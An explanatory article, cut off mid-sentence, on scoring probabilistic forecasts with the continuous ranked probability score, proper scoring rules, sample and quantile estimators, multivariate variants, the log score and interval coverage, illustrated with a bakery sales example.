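# Scoring probabilistic forecasts with CRPS and interval coverage, and why Monte Carlo dropout intervals are often too narrow

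## What a probabilistic forecast is and what makes it good

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a future value, while a point forecast gives a single number. Hospitals, electricity grid operators and financial risk managers want the distribution because their decisions depend on how far the outcome may differ from the best guess. Two common measures of a probabilistic forecast's quality are the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores the whole distribution, and interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. Neural networks usually output a single number, and Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) is a way to get a distribution from such a network with little computation. MC dropout intervals often contain fewer outcomes than their stated probability implies.

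The data are a time series, a set of observations at evenly spaced times. For example, a bakery might record how many loaves it sells each day. On Monday evening the baker knows all sales through Monday and wants to decide how many loaves to bake for Thursday. Monday is the forecast origin, the last time whose data the forecast may use. Here the forecast horizon, the number of steps from the origin to the day being forecast, is three days.

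Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, considers it essential to state both, and notes that for nearly all methods errors grow with the horizon because the errors of each step accumulate. Errors can grow even when the data have no trend or seasonality, as in the 50 weeks of simulated sales in *A simple example*, a chapter of an online book on demand forecasting. The forecast errors there have a standard deviation of 467 units one week ahead, 480 two weeks ahead and 504 three weeks ahead.

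A point forecast for the bakery might be 100 loaves, but that number doesn't help the baker weigh stale bread against lost sales. For that, the baker needs the predictive distribution, which is the probability distribution the forecaster issues for Thursday's sales given everything observed up to Monday. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes point forecasts, quantiles and intervals as all being summaries of this distribution.

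### Formula, quantiles, samples

A predictive distribution can be given as a formula, such as a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 100 loaves and standard deviation 20. The standard deviation of a predictive distribution is called its spread. A central 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability below its lower end and 2.5% above its upper end. For a normal distribution, those ends lie 1.96 spreads from the mean, so the interval here runs from 100 − 1.96 × 20 to 100 + 1.96 × 20, or about 61 to 139 loaves.

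Other forecasters issue a set of quantiles. The quantile at level 0.85 is the number of loaves that sales will stay at or below with probability 85%. For the bakery it is about 121, so a baker content to run out on 15% of days would bake that many. A central 95% interval runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile. If a forecaster issues only the levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the widest central interval available is 80%, and anything wider requires a guess about the shape of the tails. Even with levels from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, the endpoints of the 95% interval need a little interpolation.

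The remaining form is a set of samples, a list of possible values for Thursday. One old way to make them, which Besher and colleagues describe, is to add to the point forecast an error drawn at random from the forecaster's past errors, and repeat this many times. Newer generative models produce the samples directly, and *AI Foundation Model for Time Series with Innovations Representation* (2025) points out that they estimate the same conditional distribution as any other probabilistic forecast. With 1,000 samples, the central 95% interval runs from the smallest to the largest value left after discarding the lowest 25 and the highest 25. With 20 samples this doesn't work, because 2.5% of 20 is half a sample.

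Choosing the form of a forecast partly means choosing its assumptions. *A simple example* gives a point forecast of 2,752 units for the next week's demand and calculates two 80% intervals around it. The normal formula gives 2,154 to 3,350. Using past errors, with the five largest and five smallest removed, gives 2,302 to 3,334. The second method doesn't assume a bell curve, but each end of its interval depends on only a few observations.

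### Why point errors cannot judge uncertainty

Forecasters usually grade point forecasts by mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome on day $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the point forecast. Two forecasters both centre their distributions on 100 loaves, the first with a spread of 5 and the second with a spread of 50. If demand on Thursday is 130 loaves, both have an absolute error of 30, even though the first forecaster put almost no probability on demand that high. Their absolute errors will be the same on every day that their centres agree.

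Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows exactly which feature of the distribution the absolute error depends on. Move the point forecast $m$ up by one small step. The error grows by that step whenever the outcome lies below $m$, which happens with probability $G(m)$, where $G$ is the true cumulative distribution, and it shrinks by the same step otherwise. The expected change per unit is $G(m) - (1 - G(m)) = 2G(m) - 1$, which is zero when $G(m) = 1/2$, at the median. Any two distributions with the same median get the same expected absolute error. (Squared error has the same limitation with the mean in place of the median.)

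A forecast for Thursday gives a whole distribution, but we observe only one draw from the true distribution, so we can't compare the two distributions for that day, whatever formula we use. To judge the forecast uncertainty, we have to pool many forecasts, each for a different day and with a different history behind it.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. If the bakery's forecasts are calibrated, sales should be at or below the 0.85 quantile on about 85% of days, and similarly for every other quantile.

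A standard check records where each outcome landed in its predictive distribution. If $F_t$ is the cumulative distribution issued for day $t$ and $x_t$ is the outcome, then $F_t(x_t)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome of $x_t$ or lower. A day with 100 loaves sold under the forecast above gives 0.5, and a day with 139 gives about 0.975. Calibrated forecasts produce values spread evenly between 0 and 1. According to *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), a U-shaped histogram of these values often means the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

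Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so you can measure it from the interval widths before the outcomes are known. Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, as a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster knew μ and issued the true distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution of all outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both were calibrated, and their central 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, respectively. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 wide, while the climatological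 forecaster's were 4.65 wide. In the bakery example, the climatological forecaster would issue last year's overall sales distribution every day, whether or not tomorrow is a Saturday.

Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. This means preferring the forecaster with the narrowest distributions among those whose probabilities match observed frequencies. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, add the qualification "on the basis of the available information set". A baker without a weather report cannot fairly be expected to match the sharpness of one who has it.

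The principle is a useful guide, but a calibration check that pools all days can mislead. Gneiting and colleagues construct a case in which a forecaster passes the pooled check and is sharper than the ideal forecaster. Suppose Saturday sales have a true spread of 20 loaves and Tuesday sales a true spread of 5. Both are bell-shaped, and the forecaster knows their means. For Saturdays the forecaster issues an equal mixture of two bell curves with spreads 20 and 10, and for Tuesdays the same shape at half the width. Over Saturdays and Tuesdays together, the stated probabilities match the frequencies at every level. But the Saturday forecast is too narrow, with a spread of 15.8 instead of 20, and the Tuesday forecast is too wide, with a spread of 7.9 instead of 5. The average spread is 11.9 loaves, compared with 12.5 for the ideal forecaster. Checking calibration separately on the kinds of day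 that matter would reveal both errors.

### Proper scoring rules

It would be convenient to have one number that reflects both calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule takes a predictive distribution and the outcome and returns a number, and here a lower number is better. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the distribution they actually believe. Write $S(P, Q)$ for the expected score of the forecast $P$ when the outcome really comes from $Q$. Then, in the form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use, the rule $S$ is proper if

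$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } Q.$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Absolute error is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the right median ties for the best expected score. Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004), treat scores as rewards, which reverses the inequality.

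Modifying a proper score can easily make it improper. Lindgren gives the example of an early attempt to improve on squared error by adding the forecaster's own variance as a penalty, $(y - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast and lower scores are better. The score seems sensible because it penalises both a bad centre and a vague distribution. But if the bakery's true standard deviation is 20 loaves and the forecaster has the mean right, honestly reporting σ = 20 gives an expected score of 400 + 400 = 800, while claiming certainty, with σ = 0, gives 400. Choosing between forecasting methods by this score would therefore favour overconfident ones.

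A small change repairs it. The Dawid–Sebastiani score divides the squared error by the variance and adds the variance's logarithm:

$$\frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

If the forecast mean is correct and the true spread is 20, the score's expected value is 6.99 for σ = 20, 8.61 for σ = 10 and 7.63 for σ = 40. Lower is better, so the true spread scores best, and halving it worsens the score more than doubling it does. The score depends only on the forecast's mean and variance, so it is proper but not strictly proper. The CRPS is strictly proper and has the same units as the forecast quantity, here loaves.

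In practice, one averages a score over many days and prefers the forecaster with the lower average. If the score is proper, no forecast will average better than the true distribution in the long run. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### Observation noise and model uncertainty

The spread of a predictive distribution has two sources, and a forecaster can include one and forget the other. The first is observation noise (also called aleatoric uncertainty). Suppose a bakery's Thursday sales vary around a fixed long-run average with a spread of 20 loaves, because customers fall ill, have guests or choose rice instead of bread. A baker who knew the long-run average exactly would still face this variation.

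In reality the baker has to estimate the average from past Thursdays. An estimate from four Thursdays has a spread of 20/√4 = 10 loaves, which falls to 2 with 100 Thursdays. This uncertainty about the average is called model uncertainty (or epistemic uncertainty). As Kendall and Gal (2017) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, more data can reduce model uncertainty but not the noise in the observations.

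The two variances add. If θ stands for the unknown quantities in the model (here just the long-run average), then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\big).$$

The first term is the observation noise, averaged over the models that remain plausible. The second measures how much the mean varies across those models. With four Thursdays of data, the total variance is 400 + 100 = 500, which gives a standard deviation of 22.4 loaves. With 100 Thursdays, it is 400 + 4 = 404, which gives a standard deviation of 20.1 loaves.

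When an estimate of 100 loaves is based on 100 Thursdays, leaving out the model uncertainty barely changes the forecast, but leaving out the noise gives a 95% interval of about 96 to 104, which would contain only about 15% of Thursdays. That interval is still valid for the long-run average. Statisticians call it a confidence interval, and Chatfield reserves the term prediction interval for one that should contain the future value itself.

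The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less fixed than the formula suggests. If the baker starts recording the weather, some of the noise becomes predictable. The two kinds also don't cover everything. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of uncertainty in time series forecasts: the random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the historical pattern will continue. The random error is observation noise, and the parameter estimates and choice of model belong to model uncertainty. The last source doesn't fit well under either kind, because a longer record of old Thursdays won't help the baker if a supermarket opens across the road.

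All of this also applies to neural networks, including the recurrent networks that forecasters often use for series like the bakery's. A recurrent network processes the observations in order and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the newest observation. It computes the forecast from the final state. Training on past data determines the network's weights, the numbers that control each update and are the same at every step.

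For such a network, θ is the whole set of weights, often many thousands. Many settings of the weights may fit the bakery's records about equally well but give different forecasts for Thursday, and that variation is the model uncertainty. A network that outputs only a mean does not estimate the observation noise, so the forecaster has to estimate it separately, for example from past errors, or give the network a second output for the variance, as Kendall and Gal do.

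## The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS measures how far a predictive distribution lies from the outcome, one threshold at a time. Take the bakery's forecast for Thursday, a normal distribution with mean 100 loaves and spread 20, and ask whether sales will be 110 or fewer. The forecast gives this a probability of 0.69. If the bakery then sells 130 loaves, the answer is no. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the squared difference between the probability and the answer is 0.69² = 0.48. Forecasters call this squared difference the Brier score. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold $x$ on the number line:

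$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome of $x$ or lower, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ equals 1 if the outcome $y$ is at or below $x$ and 0 otherwise. $F$ climbs from 0 to 1, the indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at $y$, and the CRPS is the area under the squared gap between them. Probabilities have no units and $x$ is in loaves, so the score is in loaves. Lower is better, and the score is 0 only if the forecast put all its probability on the exact outcome.

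### Distances and quantiles

The same number comes out of a formula about distances. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the predictive distribution. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

The term $\mathbb{E}|X - y|$ is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. It would be a poor score on its own, because a forecaster could minimize its expected value by putting all the probability on the median. The other term is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Subtracting it rewards spread just enough that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe.

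Writing distances as integrals over a threshold $x$ shows that the two formulas agree. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$, $|a-b| = \int (\mathbf{1}\{a \le x\} - \mathbf{1}\{b \le x\})^2\,dx$, because the integrand is 1 when $x$ lies between them and 0 elsewhere. With $H(x) = \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$, averaging over the draws gives $\mathbb{E}|X-y| = \int (F + H - 2FH)\,dx$ and $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'| = \int (F - F^2)\,dx$. Their difference is $\int (F^2 - 2FH + H)\,dx$, which equals $\int (F-H)^2\,dx$ because $H$ is always 0 or 1, so $H = H^2$.

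In a point forecast, every draw equals the same number $m$, so the distance between draws is zero and the distance formula reduces to the absolute error, $|m - y|$. Gneiting and Raftery point out that one can therefore use the CRPS to compare point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts on one scale.

A third formula uses quantiles. The quantile loss (or pinball loss) of a number $q$, issued as the quantile at level $\tau$, is

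$$\rho_\tau(y - q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

The bakery's 0.85 quantile is about 121 loaves. Sales of 130 give a loss of 0.85 × 9 = 7.7, and sales of 100 give 0.15 × 21 = 3.2. Each loaf above the quantile costs 0.85 and each loaf below it costs 0.15. If outcomes follow a distribution $G$, raising $q$ by a small step changes the expected loss per unit by $G(q) - \tau$, so the loss is lowest where $G(q) = \tau$, at the true quantile. At level 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error. The CRPS is twice the quantile loss, averaged over all levels:

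$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_0^1 2\,\rho_\tau\big(y - F^{-1}(\tau)\big)\, d\tau$$

where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the forecast quantile at level $\tau$. This follows from the threshold formula by measuring the same area sideways. At a threshold below the outcome, the squared gap is $F(x)^2$, which equals $\int_0^{F(x)} 2\tau\,d\tau$. Add this up over all thresholds below $y$, and each level $\tau$ enters once for every $x$ between its quantile and $y$, for a total of $2\tau(y - F^{-1}(\tau))$. The thresholds above $y$ supply the other half of the loss in the same way.

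All levels count equally here. The levels outside 0.025 to 0.975, which lie beyond the ends of a 95% interval, make up only a twentieth of the average. (The losses at exactly those two levels, added and rescaled, give the interval score.)

### Why the CRPS is strictly proper

Suppose outcomes really follow $G$ and the forecaster issues $F$. At a threshold $x$, the answer is yes with probability $G(x)$, so the expected Brier score is

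$$G(1-F)^2 + (1-G)F^2 = (F-G)^2 + G(1-G).$$

Integrating over all thresholds gives the expected CRPS:

$$\int (F-G)^2\,dx + \int G(1-G)\,dx$$

The term $\int G(1-G)\,dx$ does not depend on the forecast and equals the expected score of the true distribution $G$. Forecasting $F$ instead of $G$ therefore raises the expected score by $\int (F-G)^2\,dx$. This increase is never negative, and it is zero only if $F = G$, because two cumulative distribution functions that differ at some point also differ on a short interval to its right. So the CRPS is strictly proper.

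The argument needs $\int G(1-G)\,dx$ to be finite, which holds whenever $G$ has a finite mean. If the tails of $G$ are so heavy that it has no finite mean, every forecast has an infinite expected score and no forecast beats another. Bread sales have a finite mean, so the argument applies to them.

If the bakery's true distribution is normal with spread 20, the true forecast has a long-run average CRPS of $20/\sqrt{\pi}$ = 11.3 loaves, the best possible with the same information. The best point forecast, 100 loaves every time, averages 16.0. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with the R package scoringRules*, stress that scoring rules are for comparing forecasts, and that checking whether a single forecast is adequate takes other tools, such as the histogram of $F_t(x_t)$ values. A forecaster with the right mean but a spread of 10 averages 12.2, only 0.9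 above the best possible. This weak response to a wrong spread is one reason to check coverage as well.

### Normal forecasts

For many common distributions the integral has an exact solution. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, let $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, and let $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ be the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,\big(2\Phi(z) - 1\big) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

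The $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ term comes from the distance between two independent draws, $X$ and $X'$. Their difference is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\sigma$, so its mean absolute value is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, and half of that is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. The other terms in the brackets, multiplied by $\sigma$, give $\mathbb{E}|X-y|$.

Absolute error could not tell apart two forecasters who both centred on 100 loaves with spreads of 5 and 50. The CRPS can, as this table of scores in loaves shows:

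| Forecast (mean 100) | 100 sold | 110 sold | 130 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 5 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 27.2 |
| Spread 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 19.9 |
| Spread 50 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 18.7 |
| Point forecast | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The narrow forecast has the best CRPS when sales equal its centre and scores much worse than the others when sales are 130. The widest forecast scores best at 130, but its CRPS is almost 12 loaves even when sales equal its centre.

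### Estimating the score from samples

A forecaster who only has samples, as in MC dropout, has to estimate the score. With samples $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the obvious way is to replace the averages in the distance formula by averages over the samples:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|$$

Suppose the samples are 8, 10 and 12 and the outcome is 13. The distances to the outcome are 5, 3 and 1, which average 3. The distances between samples are 2, 4 and 2, and the double sum counts each of them twice, for a total of 16. The plain estimate is 3 − 16/18 ≈ 2.11.

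Three of the nine pairs in the double sum match a sample with itself, so their distance is zero. Two independent draws from a continuous distribution would practically never coincide, so these pairs make the average distance between samples too small. The fair estimate leaves them out and divides by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$. Here that gives 3 − 16/12 = 1.67.

The plain estimate is the exact CRPS of the distribution that puts probability 1/3 on each of 8, 10 and 12. The threshold formula gives the same value, since the squared gap is 1/9 from 8 to 10, 4/9 from 10 to 12 and 1 from 12 to 13, for an area of 0.22 + 0.89 + 1 = 2.11. But as an estimate of the CRPS of the distribution the samples were drawn from, it is too high by $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|/(2M)$ on average. If the observation comes from that same distribution, the excess is exactly $1/M$ of the expected score, or 10% with 10 samples,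 2% with 50 and 0.1% with 1,000.

The excess also grows with the spread, so a plain estimate from few samples favours forecasts that are too narrow. If the true spread is 20 loaves and each forecast has 10 samples, the normal forecast with the lowest expected plain score has a spread of 16.5. With three samples, that spread falls to 10.7. Under the fair estimate, the best spread is 20 for any number of samples.

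Ten samples per case is a realistic number. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, introduce TimesX, a benchmark of 190 series such as commodity prices and search trends, each with accompanying text. They ran each method 10 times per case, treated each run as one sample and used the fair estimate, in a version that sorts the samples first:

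$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n} |x_n - y| + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n} x_n - \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{n} (n-1)\,x_n$$

For 8, 10 and 12 this is 3 + 10 − 11.33 = 1.67 again. Sorting avoids going through every pair of samples, and 1,000 samples have about half a million pairs. GPT-4o scored best at 0.258, and the other two language models scored 0.276 and 0.277. Three forecasting models that were given only the numbers scored 0.278, 0.293 and 0.327. Most of the gaps between these scores are smaller than the 10% or so that the plain estimate would have added, and it would have added more for methods whose runs varied more.

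According to *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026), the fair estimate is fair and unbiased only if the samples are independent draws from one distribution. Weather forecasting papers differ on which estimate to use. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), on forecasts several weeks ahead, uses the fair version so that the score does not depend on the number of ensemble members (the separate forecasts that serve as samples). *WeatherNext 3* (2026) uses the plain version because its ensemble combines models from several training runs, so its members are not independent draws from one distribution. The paper adds that the plain score better reflects the forecasts users would receive, rather than those of a hypothetical infinite ensemble, and that the difference is small with about 50 members.

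Both positions are reasonable, depending on the purpose of the score. If the baker will act on 20 samples and nothing else, the plain score of those samples is the relevant one. If the purpose is to judge whether a method has the right distribution, and the number of samples depended only on the available computing power, the fair estimate is better. However, the fair estimate only makes sense as an average over many cases. With two samples, it is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, however far apart they are. For example, if the samples are 60 and 140 loaves and the baker sells 100, the fair estimate is 0 and the plain estimate is 20.

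With hundreds of samples, the choice of estimator makes little difference. In *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022) estimated the score of a standard normal forecast for an outcome of 0, using between 200 and 5,000 samples. All the methods they tried came close to the exact value of 0.2337, which is given by the closed form. One method, which computed quantiles from the samples and averaged the quantile losses, did well with about 500 samples provided it used more than 20 levels.

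### Estimating the score from nine quantiles

Many benchmarks use far fewer than 20 levels. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial time series, computes

$$\frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_{\tau_k}\big(y - \hat q_{\tau_k}\big)$$

with $K = 9$ levels, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, where $\hat q_{\tau_k}$ is the forecast quantile at level $\tau_k$. The outermost levels are the ends of the central 80% interval, so nothing the forecaster believes beyond that interval enters the score. Two forecasters who agree on the nine quantiles get identical scores even if one has a 95% interval twice as wide as the other's. The average is still a proper score for the nine quantiles, but it is not strictly proper for the distribution. A benchmark of this kind therefore provides no evidence about 95% intervals.

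The nine-level average also differs from the full CRPS. In the bakery example, a normal forecast that matches the true distribution has a nine-level average of 12.3 loaves and an exact CRPS of 11.3. The average is about 9% higher because it leaves out the levels near 0 and 1, which have the smallest expected losses. For a point forecast, both scores equal the absolute error, so the ratio of the probabilistic forecast's score to the point forecast's score also rises by about 9%. A score computed from nine quantiles should therefore never be compared with one computed from samples.

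### Scaling and averaging across series

Within one series, the CRPS can be averaged over days. Across series, the units may differ, and a score of 11 loaves and a score of 40 euros have no meaningful average. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS scales with the data, so measuring in dozens instead of loaves divides every score by 12 and leaves the comparison between forecasters unchanged. Any fixed divisor can therefore be used within a series, and benchmarks use different ones.

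One option is to divide by the size of the outcomes. *Zeus* (2026), a paper on a forecasting model, adds up the quantile losses over time and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. For the bakery, a score of 11.3 loaves on average sales of 100 becomes 0.113. This ratio is easy to interpret for sales, but it is misleading for quantities with an arbitrary zero. An average CRPS of 2 degrees is 0.2 of an average temperature of 10 °C but 0.007 of the same temperature in kelvin.

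Adding up before dividing matters because dividing each day's CRPS by that day's sales would make the score improper. Suppose the baker believes that sales will be either 50 or 150 loaves, with equal probability. Dividing by sales gives errors on a 50-loaf day three times the weight of errors on a 150-loaf day, so a forecast of 75% for 50 loaves and 25% for 150 gets the best expected score. When the divisor is a sum over many days, one day's outcome barely changes it, and the distortion nearly disappears.

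Dividing by a number computed from past data avoids the problem. *TimeRSI* (2026), a paper on adapting forecasting models to new tasks, contrasts the two approaches. The scaled quantile loss divides by past seasonal differences, such as the average change in bakery sales from one Thursday to the next, while the CRPS in the TIME benchmark divides by the outcomes being scored.

The TIME benchmark, from *It's TIME* by Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), covers 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks. According to *$t_0$* (2026), which tests a forecasting model on TIME, the benchmark ranks models overall by dividing each task's CRPS by that of the seasonal naive forecast and taking the geometric mean over the 98 tasks. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last season, so for the bakery it would predict last Thursday's sales for this Thursday. Because it is a point forecast, its CRPS is its absolute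 error. One version of the model in *$t_0$* scored 0.555, which means its CRPS is typically a little over half that of the seasonal naive forecast.

The ratios are averaged with a geometric mean so that the comparison does not depend on which method is the baseline. Suppose a forecaster has half the naive method's score on bread and double its score on cakes. The ordinary mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which suggests that the forecaster is 25% worse than the naive method. But with the forecaster as the baseline, the naive method's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the naive method looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. A drawback is that equal proportional gains count the same on every series, so going from 0.02 to 0.01 on a series that is trivial to forecast improves the overall score as much as going from 1 to 0.5 on a hard one.

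Small differences in these totals deserve caution. The 0.555 was 3.5% behind the leading entry, and *TimeRSI* reports a gain from 0.536 to 0.528, or 1.6%. These comparisons are valid because TIME applies the same procedure to every model, but it is less clear whether they would hold on other series. Liu and colleagues recomputed each model's scaled absolute error on random subsets of their 190 series. With 10 to 40 series, the scores varied so much that the order of the models could change substantially with the choice of series.

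### Several series at once

A bakery that forecasts bread, rolls and cakes together may also care whether they sell out on the same days. Averaging the CRPS of each product ignores this, because each score depends only on the distribution of one product. It also ignores whether errors on Thursday and Friday go together. CRPS-Sum is a popular attempt to account for the dependence between products. It adds up the products within each sample, does the same for the outcomes, and computes the ordinary CRPS of the total. If the forecaster is wrong about how the products move together, the spread of the total will be wrong.

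CRPS-Sum is proper but not strictly proper, and Koochali and colleagues show that it can give bad forecasts good scores. If one series is always the exact negative of another, their total is always zero, so any forecast whose two series cancel in the same way gets a perfect score, whatever it predicts for each of them. They also tested the measure on daily exchange rates for eight currencies. Their dummy forecaster averaged the last observed values of all eight, added a tiny amount of random noise and issued the result as the forecast for every currency. Eight copies of the average add up to the right total, so the dummy's CRPS-Sum was 0.0049, better than the 0.0070 of GP-Copula, a neural method from the paper that proposed CRPS-Sum. But the average CRPS of the individual currencies was 0.4425 for the dummy and 0.0092 for GP-Copula.

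A better dummy repeated each currency's own last value, again with a little noise. Its CRPS-Sum was 0.0048, and its ordinary CRPS, 0.0077, was also lower than GP-Copula's. This suggests that repeating the last value is very hard to beat as a forecast of daily exchange rates, and that GP-Copula did not beat it. The result is not evidence of a flaw in CRPS-Sum.

Koochali and colleagues also simulated two normal series with a known correlation. Getting the correlation wrong changed CRPS-Sum a lot when the true correlation was negative and hardly at all when it was positive. This difference comes partly from how they measured sensitivity. With variances of 1 and correlation $\rho$, the total has variance $2 + 2\rho$, so near $\rho = -1$ the best possible score is close to zero and any error is proportionally large. Still, users who don't know the true correlation can't tell which case applies.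 Koochali and colleagues recommend looking at the CRPS of each series before CRPS-Sum. An alternative is the energy score, which replaces the distances in the CRPS formula with distances between whole vectors. It is strictly proper, though they note that it distinguishes forecasts less well as the number of series grows.

### The log score

The main rival of the CRPS for a single series is the log score,

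$$\text{LogS}(F, y) = -\log f(y),$$

where $f$ is the density of the predictive distribution. It is strictly proper for distributions that have a density. For a normal forecast it equals half the Dawid–Sebastiani score plus a constant.

The log score depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, calls such scores local and scores like the CRPS distance-sensitive. Suppose the bakery sells 130 loaves. One forecaster split the probability evenly between two narrow bell curves with spread 1, centred on 130 and 125. Another split it evenly between two curves of the same spread, centred on 130 and 60. Both gave 130 the same density, so both get a log score of 1.61. Their CRPS values are 1.4 and 17.6 loaves, because the second forecaster put half the probability about 70 loaves away from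 the outcome.

Statisticians have argued about which behaviour is right. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo's view that only the probability a scientist gave to a small interval around the true value should count, and report that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. Bernardo also proved that, under mild conditions, the log score is the only proper score determined entirely by the density at the outcome. Distance seems to matter for the baker, because a forecast with a mean of 125 would have led to nearly the right number of loaves, while one with a mean of 60 would not.

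The log score and the CRPS differ most on outcomes to which a forecast gave almost no probability. For the forecasters with mean 100 and spreads of 5 and 50, the log scores are 20.5 and 5.0 when 130 loaves sell, and 2.5 and 4.8 when 100 sell. The narrow forecaster needs seven days with sales of exactly 100 to make up for one day with sales of 130. Under the CRPS, the narrow forecaster scores 8.5 loaves worse than the wide one on a 130-loaf day and 10.5 loaves better on a 100-loaf day, so one 100-loaf day is enough. The log score is therefore much better at detecting overconfidence, but one strange outcome, or one typing error in the sales records, can determine which forecaster scores better overall.

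The CRPS can directly grade point forecasts and lists of samples, which the log score cannot because they have no density. One can fit a smooth density to the samples and compute the log score from that, but Jordan and colleagues warn that this can be fragile. They prefer to average the densities that the model gives under each sampled setting of its parameters, when these are available. The CRPS also handles forecasts that put positive probability on a single value, such as zero sales on a day when the bakery might close.

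Someone who cares mostly about high demand can use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared gap at each $x$ by a weight $w(x)$ before integrating and remains proper. If only values above some threshold matter, scoringrules describes an easy way to compute it, which is to raise any sample or outcome below the threshold to the threshold and then take the ordinary CRPS. With a threshold of 11, the samples 8, 10 and 12 become 11, 11 and 12, the outcome stays at 13, and the plain estimate falls from 2.11 to 1.44.

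## Prediction-interval coverage and the interval score

When a forecaster issues intervals, the simplest check is to count how many outcomes fell inside them. Empirical coverage is that share:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}$$

Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper ends of the interval for day $i$. If the bakery's 95% intervals contain sales on 186 of 200 days, the empirical coverage is 93%. Machine learning papers often call empirical coverage the prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP.

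Widening the intervals can raise coverage, so careful authors also report the mean width, the average of $u_i - l_i$. Many divide it by the range of the outcomes to compare series with different units, but the result then depends on the two most extreme outcomes. If the bakery's sales run from 60 to 140 loaves, one festival day with 260 loaves raises the range from 80 to 200 and cuts the normalized width by 60%, even though the intervals haven't changed.

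Wider intervals don't always contain more outcomes. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Uncertainty*, compared versions of a forecasting network that differed only in the part that outputs the variance. One version estimated the variance of each future step separately. At a horizon of 96 steps, its 95% intervals covered 91.2% of outcomes with a mean width of 1.84 standard deviations of the series. Another version used a recurrent network to carry information about volatility from step to step. Its intervals covered 94.4% of outcomes with a mean width of 1.53, because they were wider where the errors were large.

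### Sampling error

Even perfect 95% intervals rarely contain exactly 95% of a finite set of outcomes. If each interval contains its outcome with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the standard error of the empirical coverage is

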